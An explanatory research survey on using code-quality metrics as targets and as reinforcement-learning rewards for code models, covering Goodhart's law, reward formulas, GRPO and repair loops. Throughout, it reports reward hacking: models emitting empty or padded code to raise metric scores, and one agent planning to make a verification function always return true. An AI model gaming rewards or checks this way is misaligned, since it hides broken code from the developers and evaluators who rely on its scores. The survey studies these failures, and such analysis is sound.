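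Researchers can estimate the first average from any project with a defect record, and nearly all defect studies so far estimate only that one. Estimating the second requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2023) cites a survey that found only 31 software engineering studies with any causal analysis. *End to End Software Engineering Research* (2021) outlines a suitable experiment in which researchers remove a code smell from some of the files that have it, leave the others as a control group, and compare what happens next.

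### Splitting a function with 12 decisions

Suppose the function `refund` has 12 decisions: four about the ticket, four about the customer and four about the payment. Its cyclomatic complexity is 13, above McCabe's limit of 10. A programmer moves the customer and payment decisions into two new functions, which `refund` then calls.

| | One function | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 12 | 4 + 4 + 4 |
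| Highest complexity | 13 | 5 |
| Average complexity | 13 | 5 |
| Total complexity | 13 | 15 |

The program behaves as before, so any bug it had, such as refunding staff tickets twice, remains. But every function is now within the limit, and erosion, the SlopCodeBench metric, falls from 1 to 0. The total rises by 2 because each new function adds 1. A model rewarded for a low maximum would learn to make such splits, and one rewarded for a low total would learn to avoid them, whether or not they helped a reader.

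Whether a split helps depends on where the programmer makes it. The new functions might lead to either of these calls:

```python
if not customer_is_eligible(booking.customer):

fee, flag = refund_part_2(booking, today, rate, fee, flag, seen)
```

A reader can understand the first call from its name and skip the function's body. To follow the second, the reader has to know what six values mean at that point and how the function changes two of them. The split moved complexity from the branches into the call, where cyclomatic complexity does not measure it.

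da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, tracked the eyes of 32 beginners as they worked out what small programs print. Each program had one version with all the logic in one block and another with part of it in a separate, named method. For two programs, including one that calculates a factorial, the separate method cut the time spent on the affected lines by 70 to 79 per cent. For three others, including one that calculates the area of a square, it raised the time by 108 to 167 per cent. Participants often looked back and forth between the call and the method, even when the method had a meaningful name.

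Professionals may react differently, but they don't always benefit from splitting either. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2015) found that a "clean code" refactoring of an industrial system made some code easier to understand and some harder, and it suggests that an unfamiliar style can slow developers down at first. Chowdhury and colleagues found that long methods usually needed more maintenance than code divided into helper methods. However, developers had chosen which methods to divide, probably where it made sense, whereas a model that splits every function above a limit doesn't make that choice.

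### Comparing modules and comparing solutions

Most validation studies compare modules that do different jobs, such as `refund` and `ticket_price`. In training, a model may write several solutions to one task, and the algorithm then has to favour the better version of `refund`. A correlation across modules says little about which version that is. This is an inference from the designs of the studies, not a result they report, but invented figures show how it could happen:

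| Task | Simpler solution: complexity / defects | More complex solution: complexity / defects |
|---|---|---|
| Price a ticket | 2 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| Reserve a seat | 6 / 3 | 8 / 2 |
| Refund a booking | 10 / 5 | 12 / 4 |

Across the six programs, complexity and defects have a correlation of 0.83, so complexity would predict defects well. But within each task, the simpler solution has one more defect, perhaps because it leaves out a check for a full hall. A reward for low complexity would therefore favour the worse solution in every task.

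Posnett's readability score correlated somewhat with ratings across different AI-generated snippets, but it usually did not fall when Wang and Barr damaged a class. The MaintainCoder results are more encouraging, since every system was given the same problems and lower complexity still went with higher pass rates on two of the three problem sets. But these are averages for whole systems, and the correlation may arise because a more skilful model writes code that is both simpler and more often correct.

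### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law affects every imperfect metric. If a score is the sum of quality and random error, the programs with the highest scores tend to have both high quality and random error that raised their score. If quality and error are normally distributed and the score correlates with quality at r, a program z standard deviations above average on the score will be, on average, only r × z standard deviations above average in quality. Scalabrino's readability score had a correlation of 0.34 with ratings of AI-generated Java, so a snippet two standard deviations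 above average on that score should be rated about 0.7 standard deviations above average, which is still better than a snippet chosen at random.

That conclusion depends on the type of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, the relationship between the metric and quality can reverse among the top scores. Line counts can have such errors. Some tools rewrite JavaScript files with thousands of statements on one line so that web pages load faster. A search for the files with the fewest lines would put these almost unreadable files first.

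In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Someone could split `refund` further, into 12 functions, each with one decision and a complexity of 2. Few programs in the validation studies would have been split this finely throughout, so the studies' correlations don't show whether doing so helps. The eye-tracking results suggest it might not, since extracting a trivial calculation slowed readers down. In the most extreme case, an empty program has no branches and no warnings, but it does nothing.

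The causal form arises when someone acts on the metric in a way that bypasses quality. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores without teaching them anything. Squeezing `f` onto five lines likewise raises its Maintainability Index without improving the code. Sometimes the metric and quality merely share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which being informative makes answers both longer and better, but favouring length only makes them longer. Similarly, careful developers may write more comments and fewer bugs, but learning to add comments doesn't make a model careful.

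The adversarial form involves a second party with its own incentives. In a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A developer whose bonus depends on mypy's error count can lower it by annotating everything as `Any`. A model trained to lower the same count can learn to do this too, even without intending to cheat, because training reinforces any edit that lowers the count.

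### Programs altered to improve a metric

Researchers were optimising code metrics automatically long before language models could write programs. In search-based refactoring, a tool makes a small change that should not affect a program's behaviour, such as moving a method to another class. It keeps the change if the metric improves and undoes it if not, then tries another.

*Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues, 2012) used this method to test five metrics of cohesion, which is how far the parts of a class belong together. The study applied 3,453 refactorings to eight Java programs, and the tool kept any change that improved at least one of the five metrics. When the metrics were compared in pairs, both moved in the same direction or both stayed the same in 45 per cent of cases. Only one moved in 17 per cent, and one improved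 while the other got worse in 38 per cent.

These figures leave out changes that made all five metrics worse, so agreement across all possible changes is probably higher. But an optimiser also rejects such changes, so the 38 per cent is still relevant to training. If a reward adds up several cohesion metrics, many edits will raise one and lower another.

Even metrics that usually agree can reward a bad change. When the tool optimised a cohesion metric called LSCC on a graphics program, an older metric, TCC, rose with it, with a correlation of 0.8. But LSCC also rewarded moving data used by only one method into a parent class with no data of its own, which the researchers considered harmful. When they then optimised TCC, using versions of both metrics that count inherited methods and data, the correlation between the two was −0.8.

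Metrics can also fail to match engineers' opinions. For *Search-based Refactoring* (Simons, Singer and White, 2015), 49 software engineers each rated the design in one of ten class diagrams for understandability, reusability and flexibility. Five of the diagrams were for a cash machine and five for a cruise booking system. None of the 15 correlations between these ratings and five metrics was significant, and the strongest was −0.27, between coupling and understandability.

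With 49 ratings, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study can't rule out weak relationships. The engineers' explanations are more informative. When asked about understandability, 22 said they needed more than the diagram, such as the requirements or how the program behaves when run. A metric computed from the same diagram lacks that information too. Simons and colleagues also cite an attempt to optimise the structure of Apache Ant, a tool for building Java programs, but an expert did not consider the resulting design better.

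### Do metrics register real improvements?

In *Improving Code*, Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota (2018) collected 1,282 commits in which developers said they were improving cohesion, coupling, complexity or readability, and measured the Java classes before and after each commit.

| Developer's goal | Metric | Modified classes that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | LCOM | 26% |
| Cohesion | C3 (shared vocabulary between methods) | 40% |
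| Coupling | CBO | 16% |
| Coupling | RFC | 22% |
| Complexity | WMC | 13% |
| Readability | Buse and Weimer's score | 28% |
| Readability | Scalabrino's score | 38% |

In one commit, a developer replaced the number 0 with a constant named `LEFT_ALIGNMENT`, and neither readability score changed. In another, a developer tried to reduce cyclomatic complexity by moving code from an 834-line method into 42 new ones. Pantiuchina and colleagues judged the result easier to work with, but the total complexity of the class rose from 25 to 173. Each new method adds one point by default, which accounts for only 42 of the 148 extra points. The rest must come from added conditions or from how the tool counted.

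The percentages probably understate how well the metrics work. A commit may change several classes to improve one, and some developers may not have achieved what they intended. Pantiuchina and colleagues also note that some of the metrics were designed to compare different pieces of code, not small changes to the same piece.

Other researchers got better results. The University of Passau's *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* reports that most static metrics moved in the expected direction in commits meant to improve the code. SMILEVO's *Research Question and Findings*, a summary of a similar study, reports that a normalised LCOM reflected the changes developers intended to make to cohesion, and that CBO fell significantly when they wanted to reduce coupling.

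Even perfect agreement would not make a metric a safe target. These studies test whether the metric improves when a developer improves the code, but training depends on the code improving whenever the metric does. A metric that passes the first test can still fail the second, because a model may find changes that improve the metric without improving the code.

### Where metric guidance helped

Metric-guided refactoring has also produced changes that engineers accepted. Ouni (2016) describes a search that aimed to correct design defects while limiting the amount of change, keeping the design coherent and reusing refactorings from similar code. In a trial with ten engineers on a large industrial project, the proposed changes kept the design coherent. The extra goals may have ruled out changes that would have improved only the metrics.

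Language models can also hit a metric target without improving much else. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 refactor 450 Java files to remove code smells that PMD found. The number of smells fell by 68 to 73 per cent, but the Maintainability Index did not change significantly for any model. Cyclomatic complexity fell significantly only for Gemini, by 21 per cent. Gemini also deleted the most code. It removed public methods, which other files may depend on, in 71 of its 450 outputs, compared with 41 and 34 for the other two models.

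*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far. An agent using Qwen3-Coder refactored 24,620 competition programs twice, once without guidance and once guided by Code Health and a list of code smells. It couldn't see the tests in either case.

| Language | Passed the tests, unguided / guided | Passed with a higher Code Health, unguided / guided |
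|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62% / 60% | 18% / 43% |
| Java | 77% / 69% | 34% / 55% |
| Python | 82% / 79% | 34% / 60% |

With guidance, the agent was much more likely to raise the score without breaking the program, but it also broke more programs overall. The small drop in working C++ programs may be due to failed connections to the CodeScene tool, which affected about 6 per cent of the guided runs. Such failures were rare in Java, so most of the drop there came from the agent's edits. Guidance also did more harm than good on the least healthy programs, where restructuring more often broke the code.

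Borg works for CodeScene, and the study used Code Health both to guide the agent and to measure its success. Measured with a separate tool, moving code into new methods rose from 6 to 45 per cent of the agent's changes in Java, while renaming variables fell from 41 to 16 per cent. This shows that the agent restructured the code instead of just tidying it, but not that the result is easier to maintain.

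Many of the splits moved complexity into the calls, as `refund_part_2` does. In the guided Java runs, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. Code Health penalises this smell too, but the average score still went up from 8.1 to 9.0.

The agent sometimes stopped before removing every code smell. In one session, after three failed attempts to fix a graph-search function, it concluded that the remaining warning reflected the algorithm's structure and left the function alone. Hagatulah and colleagues only prompted the agent to follow the metric. If they had trained it on Code Health, any version that removed the warning would have earned a higher reward, even one that was harder to read.

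## Static metrics as training rewards

An analyzer produces a list of warnings, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each program. How a developer turns the list into that number determines which edits a model learns to make.

### From warnings to a number

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) weights each warning by its severity, adds up the weights to get a total W, and uses 1/(1 + W) as the quality reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler pass-or-fail reward of 1 if a program has no warnings and 0 otherwise. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a program's overall Pylint score, which ranges from 0 to 10, divided by 10.

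Another option is to divide the number of warnings by lines of code. Huang and colleagues did this when they compared models, because longer programs collect more warnings. Pylint's score also works this way. By default it is

```
score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other warnings) / statements
```

A developer can also penalise only the tokens that caused a warning and leave the rest of the program alone.

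Suppose a function has ten statements, one per line, and two minor warnings with a weight of 1 each. A model could delete half the function, including one warning, or keep everything and add ten harmless statements, such as extra assignments.

| Reward | Original | Half deleted | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted count, 1/(1 + W) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pylint score divided by 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
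| Warnings per line, as a penalty | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Penalty of 1 for each flagged piece of code | −2 | −1 | −2 |

A model can raise a reward based on the number of warnings by deleting code, and one based on warning density by padding the code. Neither edit changes the result of the pass-or-fail check here, but a model can always pass that check by deleting the whole function.

Warning counts favour short programs even when nobody deletes code. If each line has a 1 per cent chance of a warning, a 20-line program is clean 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 20) and a 100-line program only 37 per cent, though the long program may be longer because it checks for a full hall. It would need a fifth of the short program's warning rate per line to be clean as often. The weighted count narrows the gap, but if each warning has a weight of 1, the average reward is still 0.91 for the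 short program and 0.63 for the long one.

*Beyond Passing Tests* reports that this happens in training. Rewards based only on an analyzer pushed models toward short or empty code. This happened with the small models in Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, too.

### How GRPO compares answers

Most developers combine the quality reward with tests. Robeyns and Aitchison use

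```
reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality
```

The format score is 1 if the answer contains a single well-formed block of code, and the correctness score is the share of tests the code passes. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has no warnings scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.5, or 0.70. A program that passes every test but has a W of 5, the weight of one high-severity warning, scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/6, or 0.58. The correct program scores lower than the failing one whenever W exceeds 1.5, so even one medium-severity warning, with a weight of 2.5, is enough to reverse their ranking.

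The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It then gives each answer an advantage, which shows how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. GRPO limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

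Here is how it would treat four well-formatted answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test, W = 2.5 | 0.64 | +0.5 |
| Passes every test, W = 5 | 0.58 | −0.1 |
| Fails every test, no warnings | 0.70 | +1.1 |
| Fails every test, W = 1 | 0.45 | −1.6 |

A program that doesn't work gets the highest advantage in this group. If the group contained a correct program without warnings, that program would earn 1.0 and get the highest advantage instead. The reward therefore does little to push a model that often writes such programs to sacrifice correctness, but a weaker model may gain more by removing warnings from programs that still fail.

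Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. When the model can't solve a problem and all four answers fail every test, the advantages depend only on the warnings. If three of those answers have no warnings and the fourth has one warning of the lowest severity, with a weight of 0.5, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.7, which is larger in magnitude than any in the table.

In GRPO, a reward component cancels out if it is the same for every answer in a group. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) weights test results at 0.6 and a security score, based on warnings from the scanner Bandit, at 0.4. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit gave no warnings for any program, so the security score was 1.0 for every model. If that also happened within a GRPO group, the security score would have no effect on training from that group.

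GRPO can also affect length independently of the reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that GRPO makes answers longer, especially wrong ones. GRPO's usual formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a bad answer is penalized less when the answer is long. A reward that counts warnings favors shorter code, so the net effect on length is hard to predict.

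### Half the reward for quality

Robeyns and Aitchison built an analyzer that combines Pylint, mypy, Bandit and other tools with their own checks. It looks for complexity, unused code, missing documentation, security flaws and slow operations, and takes less than a second per answer.

Common sets of programming problems were too simple to show differences in quality between solutions. Robeyns and Aitchison therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 Python problems likely to bring out quality issues, each with poor starter code for the model to improve. One problem asks for the total priority of a list of tasks. Its starter code scrambles every category name with MD5, an outdated security function, and writes each step to a log file, neither of which the task requires.

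They trained three small models with the quality reward and compared them with control versions trained without it:

| Model | Quality, control / trained | Correctness, control / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.22 |

The quality scores were high from the start. If every program had either no warnings or one warning of weight 1, Qwen's gain would mean that the share of programs without warnings rose from 53 to 76 per cent.

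OLMo lost more than a quarter of its correctness, although the paper concludes that the method did not reduce correctness. The reward's weights explain why training would favor this change. The fall in correctness lowered OLMo's total reward by 0.026, but the rise in quality raised it by 0.037. OLMo was also the weakest of the three models, so it had the fewest correct and clean answers to learn from. With so few problems, though, chance may account for some of the differences in correctness, including Qwen's gain.

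### Whether shorter output explains the preference

To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions from the two versions of Qwen, in random order and without saying which was which. People chose the solution from the model with the quality reward in 78.6 per cent of 159 comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 72 to 84 per cent). This is better evidence than the quality score, because the reward did not use these people's judgments. Robeyns and Aitchison did not run this check on OLMo, where it was most needed.

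The model trained with the quality reward also wrote shorter code on average, and people may prefer shorter code. The paper does not report how much shorter it was, so the size of this effect is unknown. The paper's examples are mixed. In one, the trained model dropped an unused import and a needless variable, which made the function shorter and better. In another, it wrote a longer function with type annotations, comments and extra checks, but also imported a library that it never used. In a third, it computed an MD5 hash and never used it.

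Shorter code may be a real improvement in this experiment because the starter code contained so much clutter. It would be less desirable in a task where the extra lines handle errors.

Correctness is another possible explanation. Qwen's trained version passed 12 percentage points more of the tests, and people may have noticed some of the control version's bugs. Comparing only pairs of similar length in which both programs pass the tests would separate these explanations. This comparison would still measure opinions, because participants chose a snippet without having to change it.

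### A type check as a reward

REAL, a method from Yao and colleagues, checks maintainability with mypy, which reports type conflicts and missing annotations. Its reward combines mypy's pass-or-fail result with the share of tests passed, and a program that doesn't run gets −1. If the two parts have equal weight, a program that passes every test but lacks one annotation earns 0.5, the same as one that runs and passes mypy but fails every test.

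REAL uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces answers that receive a higher reward than predicted, rather than comparing answers within a group as GRPO does.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 problems from APPS+, a set of programming problems, and tested them on 519 others. They also trained versions with only one part of the reward. These are the results for the smallest and largest models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters:

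| Model and reward | Passed the tests | No mypy warnings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.5B, mypy only | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| 0.5B, tests and mypy | 31% | 96% | 29% |
| 7B, before training | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| 7B, tests only | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| 7B, mypy only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| 7B, tests and mypy | 67% | 92% | 62% |

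Adding mypy to the reward did not make the 7B model's code less correct than training on tests alone. But the rise from 16 to 92 per cent exaggerates the improvement in maintainability, because the same mypy check provided the reward and graded the result. Much of the gain may come from the model learning to write type annotations, and missing annotations are weak evidence of a fault. The model reached 87 per cent after fine-tuning on example solutions that pass the check, so writing annotations is easy to teach.

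REAL's security experiments are stronger evidence for static rewards. SafeSQL is a set of tasks that involve database queries, like the one in `seats_for`. When the researchers trained the 7B model on tests alone, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 65 to 87 per cent, but the share that their detector considered safe fell from 88 to 6 per cent. With both parts of the reward, 86 per cent passed the tests and all were safe according to the detector.

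The fall to 6 per cent is more convincing than the rise to 100, because the model trained on tests alone had never received feedback from the detector. Even with only 85 test tasks, a drop of 82 points is far too large to be chance. Leaving quality out of the reward is therefore also risky, because a model may learn that pasting text into a query is the easiest way to pass the tests.

### Collapse to trivial code

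In early experiments on a different security dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for avoiding warnings. The model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments, which have no security flaws to detect. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports a similar failure in the Maintainability Index, which gave effectively empty output a score of 100 per cent.

The results on APPS+ suggest that collapse depends on the model. With mypy as the only reward, the 0.5B model passed the tests on 4 per cent of problems, while the 7B model fell only from 59 to 56 per cent. A stronger model can usually add annotations to a working solution, so it may have less need to simplify the program. The 7B model might still have collapsed with longer training or a reward that was harder to satisfy.

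One remedy is to count quality only when the program works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers. It recommends making execution the main reward for writing code and, where possible, adding rewards for secondary goals only after execution succeeds. Under this rule, both failing programs in the group of four answers above would earn 0.2, and the two correct ones would keep their 0.64 and 0.58. *BitsAI-Fix* (2025), a system that repairs linter errors, similarly gives no credit for correctness to a repair that doesn't compile. It also deducts points when the model submits more than one patch per error.

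Under this rule, a model learns nothing from a problem if none of its answers pass. The rule also depends on the quality of the tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an agent that planned, during a major training run, to make a verification function always return true. A program can also pass by listing the expected outputs, and such a program may be short, simple and free of warnings.

### Five rewards on four models

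Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a static reward can replace tests altogether. They used GRPO to train four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on difficult Python problems, with five different rewards: a check that the answer contains code, a check that the code parses, the Pylint score, similarity to a reference solution, and the share of tests passed. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many passes.

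The study measured how many problems each model solved on five benchmarks. Averaging its published scores gives these changes from the untrained models, in percentage points:

| Model | Pylint score | Tests | Code parses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −1.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Seed-Coder | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| DiffuCoder | +1.6 | −1.7 | −8.8 |
| Dream-Coder | +2.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Training on a score from the linter Pylint makes programs more correct, perhaps because Pylint reports undefined names and unreachable code as well as style problems. It also gives different scores to programs that all fail their tests, which may help on difficult problems, where most answers fail. Training with the Pylint score was also faster, because running the tests roughly doubled the training time for Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder.

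Ouyang and colleagues call the Pylint score a strong alternative to tests, but most of the gains they report are small, and each comes from a single training run. Seed-Coder's improvement on the HumanEval benchmark is one more problem solved out of 164.

The results also varied with the difficulty of the training problems. With the Pylint reward, DiffuCoder lost 0.8 points after training on easy problems and 1.3 after medium ones, but gained 1.6 after hard ones. Qwen2.5-Coder gained 1.1 after training on easy problems and lost about as much after medium or hard ones. Its loss after training on hard problems, where tests give little information, is evidence against the idea that a linter score helps mainly in such cases.

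Combining rewards worked better in stages than all at once. DiffuCoder's average fell by 3.8 points when it was trained on the sum of four scores, for code presence, parsing, Pylint and tests. Its average stayed about the same as before training when the researchers introduced these rewards one after another, moving on only when the model's score on the current one reached 0.8. Qwen2.5-Coder's average didn't change with all four at once and rose by 1.5 points in stages, no more than it rose with tests alone.

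The study measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether the Pylint reward made code easier to maintain. Because the score measures problems relative to the amount of code, models could raise it by padding their code, and it would be useful to know whether they did.

### Penalties on individual tokens

A single reward for the whole program doesn't show which part was wrong. In `seats_for`, a linter would flag the default list `found=[]`, but GRPO would make every token of the function less likely if the answer scored worse than the other sampled answers. A token-level reward can penalise `found=[]` alone.

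Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, do this with warnings from the linter Ruff. Tests don't show which tokens caused a failure, so the researchers spread the test reward evenly over all the code. After training with PPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 65 per cent of the problems on the benchmark MBPP, up from 46 per cent. On 80 robot programming tasks, where the reward also included simulator feedback, the number of programs that stopped with a Python error fell from 77 to 11, and the number that solved the task rose from 0 to 14.

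The gains are large, but the researchers compared the trained model only with the model before any training. Ordinary training on tests might have produced much of the improvement on MBPP. The researchers did not test the token-level part separately, and they recommend that future work do so.

Token-level penalties don't remove the effect of length, because a longer program still has more places for a warning. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues leave length bias to future work. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a second language model to mark the secure and insecure parts of a program. Its formula divides the penalty for a vulnerable program by the number of tokens, so the total penalty is the same for short and long programs. But each token marked as secure adds a fixed bonus, so a model could increase its reward by writing more security code than the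 program needs.

Omissions are also hard to penalise. If a function doesn't check whether a hall is full, no token is responsible for the missing check. A missing annotation at least has an obvious place in the code, so a developer could penalise the function's first line.

### What changed outside the reward

*Beyond Passing Tests* found 124 studies of training methods for code quality, but only 15 measured a quality other than the one they targeted. The paper's own experiment also measured such a quality. It trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with GRPO, rewarding code that passed the tests without any analyzer warnings. Before and after training, each model wrote four answers to every problem, and a program chose one using the example tests and the analyzers' warnings.

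| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, before / after | Gemma 4 26B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 / 12.9 | 20.7 / 14.0 |
| Programs with a security warning | 36% / 28% | 38% / 29% |
| Cognitive Complexity per function | 8.9 / 8.4 | 9.9 / 9.4 |
| Rating by an AI judge, out of 5 | 4.48 / 4.51 | 4.27 / 4.44 |
| Working and secure programs (CWEval) | 55% / 56% | 50% / 53% |
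| Problems solved, HumanEval+ | 94% / 88% | 86% / 93% |
| Problems solved, recent programming contests | 29% / 28% | 24% / 23% |

Maintainability warnings fell by about a third in both models. Warnings per line also fell, so shorter code can't be the only reason. Most changes on the measures that did not use the analyzers were too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions were the AI judge's higher rating of the 26B model after training and the HumanEval+ results, where one model got worse and the other better. Human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

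Choosing the best of four answers had already removed many warnings before training, so a developer who normally takes the model's first answer would see a larger drop than this comparison shows. The 31B model's code, for example, had 26.5 warnings per 1,000 lines when the model wrote only one answer.

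## Metrics and language models as judges of finished code

A developer who can't retrain a model can still apply static metrics to the code it writes. The developer can use them to rank models, choose among candidate programs, or tell a model what to repair. Choosing and repairing programs this way favours code that scores well, as training on the metrics does, so it can go wrong in some of the same ways.

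### Ranking models and picking programs

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Prashank Kadam tested thirteen current models on recent programming contests and counted the maintainability warnings in code they wrote for other tasks. Models that solved more contest problems had fewer warnings per 1,000 lines, with a correlation of −0.96. A ranking by warnings would therefore look much like a ranking by tests. But the models solved between 22 and 70 per cent of the problems, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. The overall correlation doesn't show whether warning counts could distinguish between the top three models, which all solved between 67 and 70 per cent.

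In best-of-n selection, a model writes n programs for one task and a ranking procedure keeps one of them. Suppose a model writes four versions of the cinema's `reserve` function. The procedure discards any version that fails the example tests, then picks the one with the lowest penalty, at 20 points for a medium-severity security warning and 3 for a style message:

| Candidate | Example tests | Warnings | Penalty | When the hall is full |
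|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | One security warning | 20 | Refuses the booking |
| B | Passes | Two style messages | 6 | Refuses the booking |
| C | Fails | None | 0 | Crashes |
| D | Passes | None | 0 | Sells a seat that doesn't exist |

It picks D, because the example tests never fill the hall. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that one of them has no warnings but is wrong in a way the tests miss. Kadam saw signs of this with two Gemma 4 models. As the number of candidates grew, the selected programs had fewer warnings but also passed fewer of the hidden tests in the HumanEval+ benchmark.

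### Sending warnings back for repair

Picking can only choose among programs that the model has already written. A repair loop asks for a new one. Blyth and colleagues built such a loop around GPT-4o and tried it on 470 Python tasks:

1. GPT-4o writes a program, and the analyzers Bandit and Pylint list its problems.
2. The algorithm selects a few warnings, favouring those with the heaviest penalties. It inserts each description into the program and puts tags around the code concerned.
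3. GPT-4o returns a complete new program. If the current program fails its tests, the prompt also includes the error messages.
4. The new program's score is minus its total penalty if it passes every test, and minus infinity if it fails any.
5. The algorithm keeps the new program if it scores at least as well as the current one. If both fail their tests, it keeps the one with the smaller penalty.

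The loop repeats these steps up to ten times. With two warnings per round, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05 to 13.41 per cent, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7 to 46.59 per cent. Giving GPT-4o one warning at a time worked worst, with 33 per cent of programs still breaking a style convention after ten rounds, compared with 11 per cent when it received five at once.

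The higher pass rate is weak evidence that the warnings helped. GPT-4o also received the test errors, which may have produced the whole gain. The rate could not have fallen, because the algorithm never replaces a passing program with a failing one, but other tests might have revealed new bugs.

More than half of the final programs still failed. For those, the algorithm kept whichever version had the smaller penalty, so some of the fall in Bandit warnings probably comes from programs that don't work. About 5 per cent of the revisions had more security warnings than the code they were meant to improve.

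### Revisions that pass the analyzer but not review

A developer may reject revised code that passes a static analyzer. CORE, a system by Wadhwa and colleagues, uses GPT-3.5 to propose fixes for analyzer warnings and GPT-4 to rank the fixes. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewers in CORE's user study rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that passed the security scanner CodeQL.

Such disagreements arise partly because analyzers check for risky code but often miss the removal of protective code. Kadam cites an experiment in which a model repeatedly revised its own programs. Adding a static analysis check raised the rate of hidden deterioration from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent, because the rules did not detect when the model removed defensive code. In the cinema's system, a scanner might flag a risky database query but accept a revision that no longer checks whether the customer has logged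 in.

The security techniques that Kadam tested were better at reducing warnings than at producing programs that both worked and were secure. Of the 29 techniques, 23 beat best-of-n selection on warnings, but only 6 beat it on working, secure programs.

### Ten techniques with the same number of calls

Most of the evidence for such techniques is hard to compare. Kadam reviewed 628 studies published from July 2021 to October 2026 and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. Only 17 per cent used human evaluation. Studies often compare a repair loop, which calls the model many times, with a single answer, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

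The paper's own experiments therefore gave ten techniques the same number of model calls. With four calls, an analyzer loop writes one program and revises it up to three times, whereas best-of-four writes four programs and picks one. Both used the same analyzers, and both checked programs against the example tests. The loop, adapted from that of Blyth and colleagues, kept a revision only if it passed those tests and had fewer warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 then rated the code for readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5:

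| Model | Warnings per 1,000 lines: one answer / best of four / loop | Judge's rating: one answer / best of four / loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 15.3 / 7.8 | 4.30 / 4.73 / 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 21.8 / 11.3 | 3.55 / 3.92 / 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 19.2 / 10.2 | 3.74 / 4.48 / 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 20.7 / 10.8 | 3.96 / 4.27 / 3.84 |

On every model, the loop left about half as many warnings as best-of-four, but the judge rated its code lower. On three models, the judge still rated the loop's code above a single answer. The loop therefore seems to help somewhat, but less than using the same calls to write more programs.

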